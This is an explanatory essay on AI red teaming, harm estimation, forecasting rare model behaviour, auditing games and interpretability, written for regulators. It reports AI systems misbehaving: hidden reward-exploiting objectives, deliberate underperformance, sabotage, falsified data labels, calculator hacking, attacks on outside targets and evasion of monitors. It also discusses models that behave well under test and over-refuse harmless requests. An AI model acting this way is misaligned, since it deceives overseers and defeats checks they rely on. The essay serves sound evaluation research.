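Red teamers can look for harms without a complete theory of how a model might cause them, by trying things and following up on promising results. *Reality Check* (2025) distinguishes experts, who look for deep flaws in a field they know, from members of the public, who widen the range of things that get tried. For example, a virologist may notice that a seemingly harmless answer supplies missing information for a dangerous procedure, and a teenager may find out how the model treats users of that age.

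A red team's findings depend heavily on how the exercise is organised. Bengio and colleagues list the team's make-up, its instructions, the number of rounds and the model's access to tools as influences on the result, and warn that finding no risks doesn't mean the risks are low. Many teams test the model alone and neglect the product around it, according to *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025). Such a team could talk to the calendar agent's model for weeks without seeing the leak, which happens only when the model can read a calendar and send email.

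Developers now automate much of this testing. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) describes how Microsoft's red team found fully manual testing impractical as the number of products grew, and built software to help its testers test more. More recent systems also decide what to try next. *CART* (2026) presents a system in which one component writes challenges for the target model and another judges the responses. The system starts with a broad set of challenges, then concentrates on the weaknesses it finds, varying its approach to avoid repeating the same wording.

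CART found more failures than replaying a fixed set of challenges did for every model with a baseline to compare. Its advantage was largest in tests of agents, where a tool call may do the damage and the final answer can look harmless. These counts don't estimate how often failures would happen in real use, because CART deliberately searches for failures. An automated team can run far more tests than a human one, but a harm that its judge doesn't recognise will still pass as a normal answer.

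### How many harms are still undiscovered?

*Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) notes that red teamers often describe their aim as covering a system's whole "harm surface". Nobody knows how large that surface is. Biologists have a similar problem when they estimate how many species live in a forest from the ones they have caught, and statisticians have worked on that estimation problem for decades.

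One answer is the *Good-Turing estimate*. Alan Turing developed it while breaking German codes in the Second World War, and I. J. Good published it in 1953, according to *Confidence Intervals Using Turing's Estimator* (2025). It estimates the chance that the next observation will be of a new kind:

chance of a new kind ≈ kinds seen exactly once ÷ total observations

Suppose a red team reports 200 failures of 25 kinds, and six of those kinds appeared only once. The chance that the next failure is of a new kind is then about 6 ÷ 200, or 3%. The reasoning is that if many kinds have appeared only once, many others probably haven't appeared yet. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) describes a related use, in which two statisticians treated Shakespeare's words as species and found that his writings were consistent with his knowing at least 35,000 words he never used in them.

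The radiotherapy study roughly shows how this would work for an AI tool. After the team discarded the useless suggestions, 146 remained, made up of 67 duplicates and 79 distinct failures. Each failure suggested more than once accounts for at least one duplicate, so at most 67 of the 79 came up more than once and at least 12 came up only once. The Good-Turing estimate is therefore at least 12 ÷ 146, or 8%. About one in 12 further suggestions would have been new, and possibly many more, so the search was not finished.

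*Capture-recapture* uses the overlap between two searches to estimate how much both missed. Ecologists use it to estimate fish populations by marking and releasing one catch, then counting the marked fish in a second. Suppose one red team finds 30 problems in a model and another, working separately, finds 24, with 12 in common. The second team found 12 of the first team's 30 problems, or 40%. If it also found 40% of all the problems, the total is 24 / 0.4 = 60. The two teams together found 30 + 24 − 12 = 42, so about 18 remain.

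This calculation assumes that the teams work independently, that every problem is equally easy to find, that the model stays the same between searches and that the teams agree on when two findings are the same problem. AI red teams are likely to violate the first two. They may read the same papers and use the same lists and tools, and so find the same problems.

Suppose the model really has 200 problems, of which 60 show up with the usual techniques and 140 need a technique that neither team knows. One team finds 30 of the 60 and the other finds 24, with 12 in common, as before. They calculate that 18 problems remain, when the true number is 158. Teams that are more alike tend to find more of the same problems, which lowers their estimate of how many remain.

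The Good-Turing estimate has a similar weakness, because it treats findings as random draws from one source, and red teamers don't search at random. A team that finds one successful trick and repeats it a hundred times will increase the number of findings and lower the estimate without having looked anywhere new. The estimate also depends on how finely the team divides failures into kinds. *Rarity of Singletons Matters & Supplementary Materials* (2026) notes that extending the estimate to predict how many new kinds a further search will find works reasonably well if that search is no larger than the original one, but can become unstable beyond that. A regulator therefore can't rely on a few thousand findings to predict what will happen in a billion conversations.

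Neither estimate takes severity into account. A 3% chance that the next finding is new may be a good reason to stop looking for rude answers, but not to stop looking for answers that would help someone cause a pandemic. Those could be among the kinds of harm not yet seen, even if all the unseen kinds together make up a small share. A regulator could still use both estimates as warnings, since a high figure is good evidence that the search should continue, even though a low one doesn't show that it can stop.

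### Forecasting rare behaviour

Testing can miss even well-known harms when they are rare. A developer might send a model 1,000 requests for help with a poison, see it refuse them all, and release it to a public that sends millions. Kaur (2026) calculates in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that a clean result from a test of ordinary size provides little evidence about rare, catastrophic harms. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) found a way to learn more from the same 1,000 requests.

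A model's answers to the same request vary, so a request it refused once has some chance of working on another try. Jones and colleagues measured this chance, the *elicitation probability*, for every request in a test. Much of the risk comes from the few requests with the highest probabilities, and as people send more requests, someone will find one that is more likely to work.

Researchers have found that the highest probabilities grow in a regular way as the number of requests increases. They convert each probability p into a score, −log(−log p), and plot the highest scores against the logarithm of the number of requests. The points lie close to a straight line, which the researchers fit to the ten highest scores in the test and extend to the number of requests they expect after release.

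In a hypothetical example, the best of 10 requests has a 10⁻⁸ (one in 100 million) chance of working, the best of 100 has a 10⁻⁴ chance, and the best of 1,000 has a 10⁻² chance. Every tenfold increase in requests halves the exponent. If the pattern continues, the best of 100,000 requests will work about a third of the time. A tester who sent 1,000 requests once each would probably have seen only refusals.

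Jones and colleagues tried the method on requests for instructions involving 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast how likely the most effective of 90,000 was to work, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 86% of the time. Across all the numbers of requests they tried, 72% of forecasts were that close. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of forecasts, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model. Most of these experiments measured the chance that the model would produce one particular dangerous sentence. In a smaller experiment that counted any answer with a key piece of information, the method correctly predicted, three times out of four, whether the best request would work more than half the time.

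A factor of ten is a wide margin, but a forecast that rough could still show a developer that a behaviour absent from the test will probably appear after release. However, the forecasts covered at most a thousand times as many requests as the test, and real use can far exceed that. They also assumed that the public sends the same mix of requests as the testers, but attackers change their requests when they see what works.

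Williams and colleagues at OpenAI later used real requests to forecast a new model's misbehaviour. They took conversations that people had had with an earlier model, removed the last answer and had the unreleased model write a new one. An automated auditor searched the results for unfamiliar misbehaviour, and other programs counted the known kinds. After release, OpenAI could compare the forecasts with what happened. The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

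When the rate of a behaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, the method predicted the direction of the change correctly 84% of the time. On the categories that OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts also covers, it was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for those prompts. But for GPT-5.4, its forecasts were no better overall than assuming the previous model's rates would continue. It predicted 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 conversations, while the true rate was 35.2. Most of that error came from differences between the replay and the live product, which engineers may be able to fix.

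The method's best result was finding a behaviour without anyone having to think of it first. When Williams and colleagues ran the automated auditor on a replay for GPT-5.1, it picked out calculator hacking, so OpenAI could have known about the behaviour before release. This is only one fairly common behaviour, and they found it in hindsight. Outside evaluators could do something similar without OpenAI's private data. Forecasts based on public chats from 2023 and 2024 were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations.

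Replaying one million conversations will probably miss a failure that happens once in 10 million. Replay may also miss harms from new abilities, because old conversations contain few requests for things that only the new model can do.

### Should a standard list the harms or prescribe the search?

The main argument for a list of required tests is that it is easier to enforce. A company knows in advance what it must test, a regulator can check that it did so, and the public can compare models. A company also can't comply by choosing to test only for harms its model doesn't have. A list also ensures that developers keep testing for problems they have already fixed, which can return in a new version of the model.

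Supporters of a prescribed search reply that a list describes the harms of the previous generation of models. A developer can also train a model to do well on the listed harms without making it safer in other ways. *CART* argues that a set of tests should grow, so that testers remember past failures, look for new forms of them and test again as models change. But a company can easily meet a duty to search without searching well. It could hire three similar people for a week, find nothing and report that it had searched.

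A standard can combine a minimum list of harms that every developer must test for with a search for others. The EU's Code of Practice already has this structure, but it leaves most of the search to the developer. A stricter standard would require at least two teams with different backgrounds who don't see each other's results, a minimum number of hours, access to the full system and a replay of ordinary conversations. The teams would report how many kinds of failure they saw only once and how far their findings overlapped. Serious new findings would go onto the minimum list. This would cost more than a list alone, and two thorough searches could still produce different results, but a regulator could at least check whether the search took place.

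People also disagree about which harms belong on the list. The FRONTIER Act would count only single catastrophic incidents. CDT warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could neglect the harms that most affect people. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to cover theft of models and data, misuse, unintended behaviour, and social harms such as addiction to AI and encouragement of self-harm.

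Lists of harms that concentrate on catastrophe have a reasonable defence. Society can learn from everyday harms as they happen, and laws on discrimination and consumer protection already cover some of them. But society may not get a second chance after an engineered pandemic, so scarce experts should work on that risk first. However, this argument depends on somebody noticing the everyday harms. If a million people slowly become dependent on a chatbot, there may be no single event to report.

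The harms a developer must look for also determine which methods it will pay for. Scenario models and uplift studies suit rare disasters with a clear chain of events, and Murray and colleagues don't claim that their methodology works for diffuse harms such as labour market disruption. Replaying ordinary conversations suits common harms, but a developer that must look only for catastrophes has little reason to do it. Even a replay would probably miss a user's growing dependence on the model, because OpenAI's version judges one answer at a time. Researchers would have to follow the same users for months to find it.

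## How could a regulator check that a developer understands its model?

A regulator could ask the developer to do tasks that are hard without understanding the model. A thorough search for harms is not enough to show understanding, because a developer might find 40 kinds of failure by trial and error without learning why any of them happens or which will appear next. The table lists four tasks a regulator could set, roughly from the weakest evidence of understanding to the strongest.

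| What the developer must do | How a regulator could check | How a developer could pass without understanding |
|---|---|---|
| List the harms it tested for | Read the list and the test records | Copy another developer's list |
| Predict test results | Score forecasts that the developer lodged before the tests | Predict only easy results |
| Explain why the model behaves as it does | Change the supposed cause and see whether the behaviour changes | Offer an explanation that fits only the cases it has tried |
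| Find a flaw that someone else planted | Compare the answer with the planter's record | Use tricks that work only on planted flaws |

The published frameworks and reports that most current laws rely on rarely go beyond the first row.

### Hubinger's proposal

Most safety tests measure only how a model behaves. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher who now works at Anthropic, argued in *Towards understanding-based safety evaluations* (2023) that such tests won't be enough for models that can deceive their testers. A model with a harmful goal could behave well throughout the tests and pursue it after release. Evaluators would have to outwit a capable adversary, and Hubinger thought this might be harder than training a model that never becomes deceptive. Also, if passing a behavioural test came to mean that a model was safe, companies would have little reason to work on preventing deception.

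Hubinger had no such objection to behavioural tests of ability, and returned to the distinction that July in *When can we trust model evaluations?*. Testers can train a model on a task, which pushes it to show everything it can do. Training doesn't expose bad motives in the same way, because a model that only pretends to be well-behaved already gets the highest score.

Hubinger proposed requiring developers to show that they know what sort of model their training has produced, and why. The requirement would become stricter as models became more capable, and behavioural tests of the models would continue alongside it. Hubinger said any evaluation of this understanding should accept any method of gaining it, since methods change quickly, but should demand enough understanding to catch dangerous failures. Hubinger could not point to a model that anyone clearly understood that well, and called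 designing the evaluation an open problem.

The post contains the best objections to the obvious designs. A developer might predict a model's everyday behaviour very well and still be wrong about the rare case that matters. Testers can't recreate some of those cases, because a model could wait to misbehave until it saw something they can't fake, such as the factors of a number too large for anyone to have factored. A developer could also make good predictions by training a similar model and watching what it does, without understanding either model. Hubinger thought that finding planted flaws shows how good an auditor's tools are, but is weak evidence of how well anyone understands the model up for release.

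In the comments, one reader pointed out that science can refute a theory but never prove it, so requiring developers to "prove" understanding is too strict. Another noted that theories of complex systems can always fail outside the data that support them. A follow-up comment suggested the easier standard of requiring developers to explain each failure after it happened. A regulator could enforce that today, and a company that had correctly explained every past failure would deserve some trust. But the standard would not protect against an irreversible first failure.

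### Forecasts lodged in advance

Among the harder tasks, prediction is the easiest to turn into a rule. *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (2026) bases trust in a model on the user's ability to forecast how it will behave on new inputs, and a regulator could measure that ability in a developer. The regulator would write a set of test questions and keep them secret until an agreed day. The developer's staff would then read the questions and, without access to the model, give a probability for each outcome. After they submitted their forecasts, an outside evaluator would run the tests, and the regulator would compare the forecasts with the results.

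One common way to score forecasts is the *Brier score*:

Brier score = average of (forecast probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Forecasters expect the lowest score when they report the probability they believe. Someone who thinks an event is 70% likely expects a score of 0.21 if they say 70%, and 0.30 if they say 100%.

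In this invented example, the regulator asks whether a model will do each of four things at least once in 1,000 runs. As a baseline, the regulator makes a simple forecast from the behaviour of earlier models.

| Behaviour | Developer's forecast | Baseline forecast | Did it happen? | Developer's squared error | Baseline's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes ransomware on a direct request | 5% | 5% | No | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
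| Writes ransomware in harmless-looking pieces | 70% | 50% | Yes | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| Deletes a file despite instructions to keep it | 20% | 30% | Yes | 0.64 | 0.49 |
| Reports a failed task as finished | 60% | 50% | Yes | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| **Brier score (average)** | | | | **0.223** | **0.248** |

The developer did slightly better than someone who always forecasts 50%, but was badly wrong about the deleted file. Suppose the developer is also allowed to add its own questions. It adds 36 more direct requests for malicious software and forecasts 5% for each, and the model refuses them all. The developer's score falls from 0.223 to 0.025, which looks excellent, although it knows no more about the model than before.

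The regulator can keep a developer from inflating its score with easy questions by scoring it against the baseline. On the original four questions, the developer's error was 10% lower than the baseline's. The baseline also gets the 36 added easy questions right, so the developer's advantage falls to 9%. The regulator should also choose the questions, or draw them at random from a large pool, and require an answer to each one.

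The baseline has to be strong. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compared ways of predicting a language model's behaviour and found that averaging the measured behaviour of other models worked better than asking the model about itself, even in the set-up most favourable to asking. OpenAI's replay forecasts for GPT-5.4 would have received no credit under this rule, because they were no better overall than assuming the previous model's rates would continue.

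Forecasts can also rank outcomes usefully while giving inaccurate probabilities. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (Liu and Yang, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra examined statistical models that predict how stroke patients will fare. It listed unexpected relationships in the models and gave the probability that each would hold in later patients. When a relationship that held was compared with one that didn't, GPT-6 Astra had given the higher probability to the one that held about two-thirds of the time. Yet its Brier score, on which lower is better, was 0.30, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always answering 50%. A regulator would want to know both how well a developer ranks its risks and how accurate its probabilities are, because a developer that can rank its risks may still be far too confident about how large they are.

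The Brier score is poorly suited to rare disasters. If one developer puts the chance of a catastrophic failure at 1 in 100 and another at 1 in 1,000, their scores differ by only 0.0001 when the failure doesn't happen. Even when it does, they score 0.98 and 0.998. A logarithmic score, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened, separates them better when the failure occurs, with scores of 4.6 and 6.9. No scoring rule helps much if the failure is so rare that the tests never produce it.

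Hubinger worries about developers who train a similar model and watch what it does, but this seems less serious for a regulator than for a scientist. A company that can forecast its model's behaviour accurately knows something useful, even if it learned to do so by experiment. The more serious problem is that a company whose forecasts are accurate on the questions a regulator can test may not be as accurate on the ones it can't.

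### Explanations that survive an experiment

A good explanation also makes predictions, which are often easier to check. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Gemma-3-27B, a Google model, misread a short piece of code. The code defined a random number function with two inputs named "max" and "min". For inputs of 10 and 2, the function returns numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma usually gave the range as 2 to 9. One possible explanation was that Gemma relied on the names instead of working through the arithmetic. If so, neutral names should remove the error. When the researchers renamed the inputs "a" and "b", the error fell from 26 of 30 answers to 1 of 30.

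The search for causes of a model's unexpected behaviour can be automated. One program collects 30 of the model's responses to each of many thousands of prompts, and a second AI model picks out unexpected behaviour. An AI investigator then edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways to isolate the cause, and a separate judge reviews the evidence. A complete investigation costs about one or two dollars, so a regulator could afford to check hundreds of a developer's explanations.

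Regulators need such checks because people can find a wrong explanation convincing. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) points out that an incorrect explanation can give people a coherent understanding of the wrong feature. Karvonen and colleagues found a similar problem when they trained models to explain their own behaviour. The explanations helped weaker AI forecasters predict what the models would do, but misled stronger ones with confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

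A regulator could judge a developer's explanation by how much it improves an outside forecaster's predictions. *Predictive Credit* (2026) takes this approach to explanations that AI research agents give for experimental results. If the forecaster's Brier score, a measure of forecast error, falls from 0.20 without the explanation to 0.12 with it, the explanation is worth 0.08. If the score doesn't change, the explanation is worth zero, however plausible it sounds.

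This works when someone can change the supposed cause and run the model again. Testers can't easily use it to find out whether a model behaved well because it suspected a test, since they can't simply edit the suspicion out of the prompt. A correct explanation also covers only one behaviour, so a developer could have thousands of correct explanations and still not know what the model will do in a new kind of situation.

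### Finding planted flaws

In an *auditing game*, one team trains a flaw into a model and another tries to find it without being told what it is. The organisers know what the flaw is, so they can measure how good the auditors are.

Samuel Marks and colleagues ran the best-known game at Anthropic, in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how the target model was trained. Developers often train a model using a *reward model*, a program that scores its answers. Marks and colleagues first trained the target on documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 supposed biases in reward models, including higher scores for recipes with chocolate and lower scores for advice to see a doctor. They then trained it to exploit 47 of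 these biases and to conceal that it was doing so. The hidden objective was to get high scores from the reward model, whether or not that helped the user.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) recounts that four teams investigated the model. The three that could inspect its internals and training data found the objective, and the fourth, which could only query the model, did not. This is a strong result for auditors with full access, but it comes from four teams and one model.

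Human auditors can't replay a game once they know the answer, so researchers began to use AI agents. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes an agent that solved the Marks game in 13% of attempts. It tended to fixate on its early guesses, but when the researchers ran many copies in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. A second agent wrote tests for behaviours that researchers named, and in 88% of attempts the tests distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. A third had hundreds of conversations with a model and uncovered 7 of 10 planted behaviours, though a person had to read the suspicious transcripts.

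Sheshadri and colleagues then built a larger collection of 56 target models. They trained each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as constant flattery or a secret preference for Russia's interests, and then trained it not to confess. The auditor was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, so a more capable auditor might do better. It could make ten guesses about each target, and a single correct guess counted as success. It succeeded 35.5% of the time when it could only chat with the target, and 58.0% with the best tool, which used another AI model to write many openings for the target to continue. Success also varied with how the targets had been trained, averaging 51.3% across all the tools for the easiest group and 22.2% for the hardest.

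Two further experiments show that an audit's success depends heavily on whether the flaw is hidden. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested a light version of the audit that Anthropic runs before it releases a model. They trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work, without training them to hide it, and mixed them with two harmless models. A human auditor working with an automated agent identified all five correctly within two hours. Only one of the three saboteurs could be identified from the agent's own report and scores. The agent had recorded clear evidence against the other two, but lost it when averaging and summarising about 2,100 transcripts.

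Auditors did much worse against a team that was trying to fool them. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a study led by the UK AI Security Institute, auditors examined five models, two of which performed below their ability in tests. The other three performed normally but had odd habits, such as switching languages, that were meant to provoke false alarms. After 160 person-hours, the auditors had classified one of the five correctly, missing one underperforming model and wrongly flagging all three normal ones. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, they got two of five right, fewer than the 2.5 expected from tossing a coin for each model. The study is too small to yield a reliable error rate, but it is good evidence that a capable team with time and access can fail.

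False alarms matter to a regulator because an auditor could find every flaw by reporting everything. Liu and Yang planted one flaw in each of 24 stroke models and left 8 clean. GPT-6 Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 attempts and usually listed it first. But of the 1,089 problems it reported that a program could check, 60% failed the check. Most of those were real features of the models that were too small to count, but 15% of the 1,089 described something that wasn't there. It reported at least one problem in 21 of 24 attempts on clean models. The task was also easier than auditing a chatbot, since the models had only 25 inputs and the instructions named the three kinds of problem to look for. A short program that Liu and Yang wrote for the task found all 24 flaws.

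A regulator that tested auditors with planted flaws would have to include models without planted flaws and count false alarms. It would also need many flaws, because an auditor who finds five out of five could still have a true success rate as low as 55%, at the 95% confidence level. Finding 24 out of 24 would put the rate above 88%. Repeated attempts on the same model add less evidence than attempts on different models. Liu and Yang's three attempts on each flawed model always gave the same result, so they counted their 72 attempts as 24.

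Planted flaws also have to resemble real ones. Researchers usually add a flaw to a finished model by briefly training it further. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, suspected that this makes the flaw unusually easy to read from the model's internals. They planted the same behaviours in small models by seven training methods, and matched the models for how often they showed the behaviour. Tools that read internals still varied widely in how well they worked across methods. They often did worst when the flaw had been mixed into the model's ordinary training, which is closer to how a real flaw would arise. A regulator who always planted flaws in the same way might certify auditors who were good only at finding that kind.

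Even a well-designed exam would not answer Hubinger's objection that it tests the auditor's methods and skill, not anyone's understanding of the model being released. It would still be useful, because a developer's statement that its audit found nothing is more credible if the same team, with the same tools and amount of time, has recently found most of the flaws that someone deliberately hid from it.

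### What can interpretability certify?

*Interpretability* research is the study of a model's internal workings. As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called *activations*, which researchers use interpretability tools to try to translate into something a person can understand. If the translations were reliable, a regulator could check a model's reasons as well as its behaviour, which Hubinger's argument seems to call for. Hubinger did not want to require this method, but it is the most direct one available.

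Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built a tool that describes a model's activations in plain English. One copy of the model writes a description of an activation, and a second copy tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. Training rewards both copies for accurate reconstruction, so the descriptions have to carry information about the original activation.

Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic used the tool to investigate why an early version sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The tool's descriptions suggested that the model had become fixated on the idea that the user was really a Russian speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the questions into English but left the answers in the original language. The tool also helped automated auditors in the Marks game find the hidden objective without seeing the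 training data. A commentator's post, *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* (Dubach, 2026), puts their success rate at 12–15%, which would mean they still failed most of the time.

The descriptions can also be false. Some mention names or quotations that don't appear in the text the model was reading. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were more reliable than details, and that claims recurring at several points in a text were more reliable than claims that appeared once. These rules of thumb come from checking claims against the text, which isn't possible for claims about what the model was thinking.

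Karvonen and colleagues tested whether this tool and two others help predict a model's behaviour. An AI forecaster read a conversation and estimated whether a particular edit to the prompt would change what the model did. The forecaster did no better with any of the three tools than with the conversation alone. This result held for two target models and for forecasters from three companies. The tools usually picked up both the cause and the behaviour, but an explicit statement that one caused the other appeared for only 0.6% of the edits that changed what the model did. Karvonen and colleagues also re-examined four published successes of the plain-English tool, including the Russian answers. In each case, another AI model could guess the cause from a description of the behaviour, without access to the internals.

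These findings are compatible because planted flaws are often easier to detect than natural mistakes. A flaw that researchers plant with narrow training often leaves an idea in the activations that is unrelated to the conversation, and a tool can pick it out. A natural mistake usually comes from something in the conversation itself, so nothing looks out of place. Success with planted flaws is therefore weak evidence that a tool will explain ordinary behaviour. The negative result covers only tools that read activations, and methods that trace or alter the model's calculations may do better.

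For now, a regulator could treat a reading of a model's internals as a lead, and as evidence once an experiment or the training data confirms it. The absence of a worrying reading is much weaker evidence. Developers report internal readings on questions nobody knows the right answer to, such as whether a model privately suspected it was being tested, and Karvonen and colleagues note that developers usually hedge about how far to trust these readings.

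### Do regulators need understanding at all?

American law requires a drug company to show in well-controlled trials that a medicine is safe and effective for its stated use, but not to explain how it works. Doctors have used general anaesthetics since the 1840s and have prescribed lithium for bipolar disorder for decades, though scientists still don't fully know how either works. Medicine is therefore a counterexample to Hubinger's claim that releasing powerful systems without understanding them is far from the norm in any other industry. Under the same approach to AI, a regulator would ask how often a model causes harm in a large, fair trial and leave explanations to researchers.

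Drug trials are informative for reasons that don't all apply to a frontier model. A pill has the same chemistry in the trial as in the pharmacy, but a model might behave differently because it is being tested. Regulators approve a drug for a particular condition and dose, while a general-purpose model has no single use to test. A dangerous drug usually harms only the people who take it, and regulators can withdraw it before most of them are hurt. A model that helped someone start a pandemic could kill millions of people who had never used it.

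A large trial with realistic users would tell a regulator more about how often a chatbot gives bad medical advice than any current account of the model's internals. The case for requiring understanding is strongest for deception and rare catastrophes, where nobody can run such a trial. But forecasts are also hardest to score in those cases, and auditors have done worst when somebody was trying to deceive them. A regulator could reasonably require developers to file forecasts now, along with exams that involve finding planted flaws, to check how far to trust a developer's other evidence. Nobody can yet verify enough to certify that a developer understands its model.

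## How much can a test result prove?

A test result can prove that a model did something under the conditions of the test. It is much weaker evidence of what the model won't do once millions of people use it.

Suppose a tester asks a model for ransomware 1,000 times and it never complies. The model could still be unsafe. Failures may be too rare to show up in 1,000 trials, or the test may not measure what its name suggests. The tester may not have tried hard enough, or the model may have recognised the test or learned the questions in training. A standard can reduce all of these problems, though some much more than others.

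### A thousand clean trials

Suppose the model has a probability p of failing on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in n trials is:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn)

If a model fails independently in each trial with a small probability p, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is about e^(−pn). This chance falls to about 5% when pn = 3, so if the true failure rate were above 3/n, a clean result would have had less than a 5% chance of happening. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. After n trials with no failures, the failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence.

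After 1,000 trials without a failure, the failure rate could be anywhere from zero to 0.3%, or 3,000 failures per million uses. To rule out a rate above one failure per million uses, a regulator would need three million trials without a failure.

The US helmet rule requires testing only eight helmets of each size. Statistically, if all eight pass, the failure rate could still be as high as 31% (by the exact formula, since the rule of three is too rough for small samples). But helmets from the same mould are nearly identical, so engineers can learn a lot from a few of them. A few tests reveal less about a model, because it can answer the same request differently each time.

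Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the outside evaluator Apollo Research tested it on a simulated research task. The model falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, or 0.17%, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the release. At that rate, Apollo would have had an 18% chance of seeing no falsification in 1,000 runs and an 84% chance in 100 runs. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol falsified labels in 36 of 100 runs, so 100 runs were more than enough to detect the problem in that model. A standard should therefore specify the failure rate to be ruled out and derive the number of trials from it.

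The rule of three also assumes that the trials are a random sample of future use. A tester who sends ten prompts 100 times each has run 1,000 trials but has had only ten chances to pick a prompt that causes failures. If one prompt in 100 always causes a failure, ten randomly chosen prompts will include none of those 90% of the time. Real users also write in ways that testers don't expect.

Small differences in wording can greatly change the failure rate. The UK's AI Security Institute gave the model Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulation where someone seemed to have left internet access on by accident. When the instructions didn't mention the internet, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions ruled out using it more explicitly, Astra did so in 2 of 500. A tester who used only the more explicit instructions would have underestimated the rate for users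 who don't mention the internet by a factor of 30.

A standard could require testers to draw prompts at random from a pool they describe, report each important condition separately and give a margin of error. In AI 800-3, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which includes CAISI, published a statistical method for calculating the margin of error. NIST tried the method on results from 22 models and three benchmarks, and says it often measures uncertainty more precisely than current techniques.

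Averages can hide differences that matter to users. Two AI agents might each complete 70% of their tasks, but one always fails on the same 30%, which users can learn to avoid, while the other fails unpredictably. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) argues that testers should run every task several times to find out which kind of agent they have. The Princeton researchers ran each task five times on 14 models and found that accuracy rose steadily between early 2024 and late 2025, but reliability improved only slightly.

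### Does the test measure what its name says?

A test has *construct validity* if its score reflects the property the test is named after. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from leading AI conferences. Of the articles that introduced these benchmarks, 78.2% defined what they were measuring, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, such as that of "harmlessness". Only 53.4% of the articles offered evidence that the benchmark was valid, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Fewer than one in ten benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. The review covers benchmarks only up to 2024, and newer tests may be better.

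Loose definitions matter because two tests with the same label can rank models differently. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Models that did well on one reasoning test usually did well on the others. But when the tests covered refusing harmful requests, detecting unsafe content or avoiding bias, the rankings often agreed weakly or not at all. If a law required only "a bias test", a developer could choose the one on which its model looked best.

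BBQ, a widely used bias benchmark, might not measure bias at all. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must say who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model might choose John, but so might a model that reasons poorly. Desai and colleagues found that model rankings on BBQ accuracy matched rankings on reasoning tests more closely than they matched rankings on other bias tests. BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that developers report for new commercial models.

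The scoring method also matters. Benchmarks that used an AI model as the judge tended to produce similar rankings, even when they were meant to measure different things. "Safety" may be several separate properties, so Desai and colleagues don't conclude that the safety tests are badly made. Either way, a regulator would have to name the specific harm and require more than one kind of test for it. It should also test whether models answer harmless requests, because models that are better at refusing harmful requests tend to be worse at this. A standard that tested only refusal would reward developers whose models refuse everything.

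Even a specific harm may need several tests. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, an account of its first year of testing, reports that models' performance varied greatly between areas of hacking, so a low score in one area was not enough to judge how much a model could help in the others. The institute also warned against drawing strong conclusions from automated tests alone, and used them mainly to indicate what red teaming and uplift studies might find.

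### What does a low score mean?

A high score on a hard, unfamiliar task is good evidence that a model can do it, but a low score may only mean that the testers used the wrong prompt or tools, or that the model declined to answer.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of the biology and cybersecurity questions in benchmarks run by the testing company Vals AI, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. Vals AI published two sets of scores. One counted every refusal as a failure, and the other included the answers that a different model, Claude Opus 4.8, gave when Fable 5 refused. Neither set shows how much Fable 5 knows about biology, which would matter if someone bypassed its safeguards or stole the model. A regulator therefore needs results without safeguards as well as with them.

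The number of attempts also changes the result. If a model has a 5% chance of solving a task on each independent attempt, it has a 99.4% chance of solving it at least once in 100. An attacker who can check whether the code works needs only one success.

The AI Security Institute's testers try different prompts and settings, give the model tools, train it further on similar tasks and try to break its safeguards. Even so, the institute wrote that it was still far from being able to claim that it had found the most a motivated attacker could get from a model. A model might also underperform on purpose. When OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform, Astra could evade even monitors designed to catch this.

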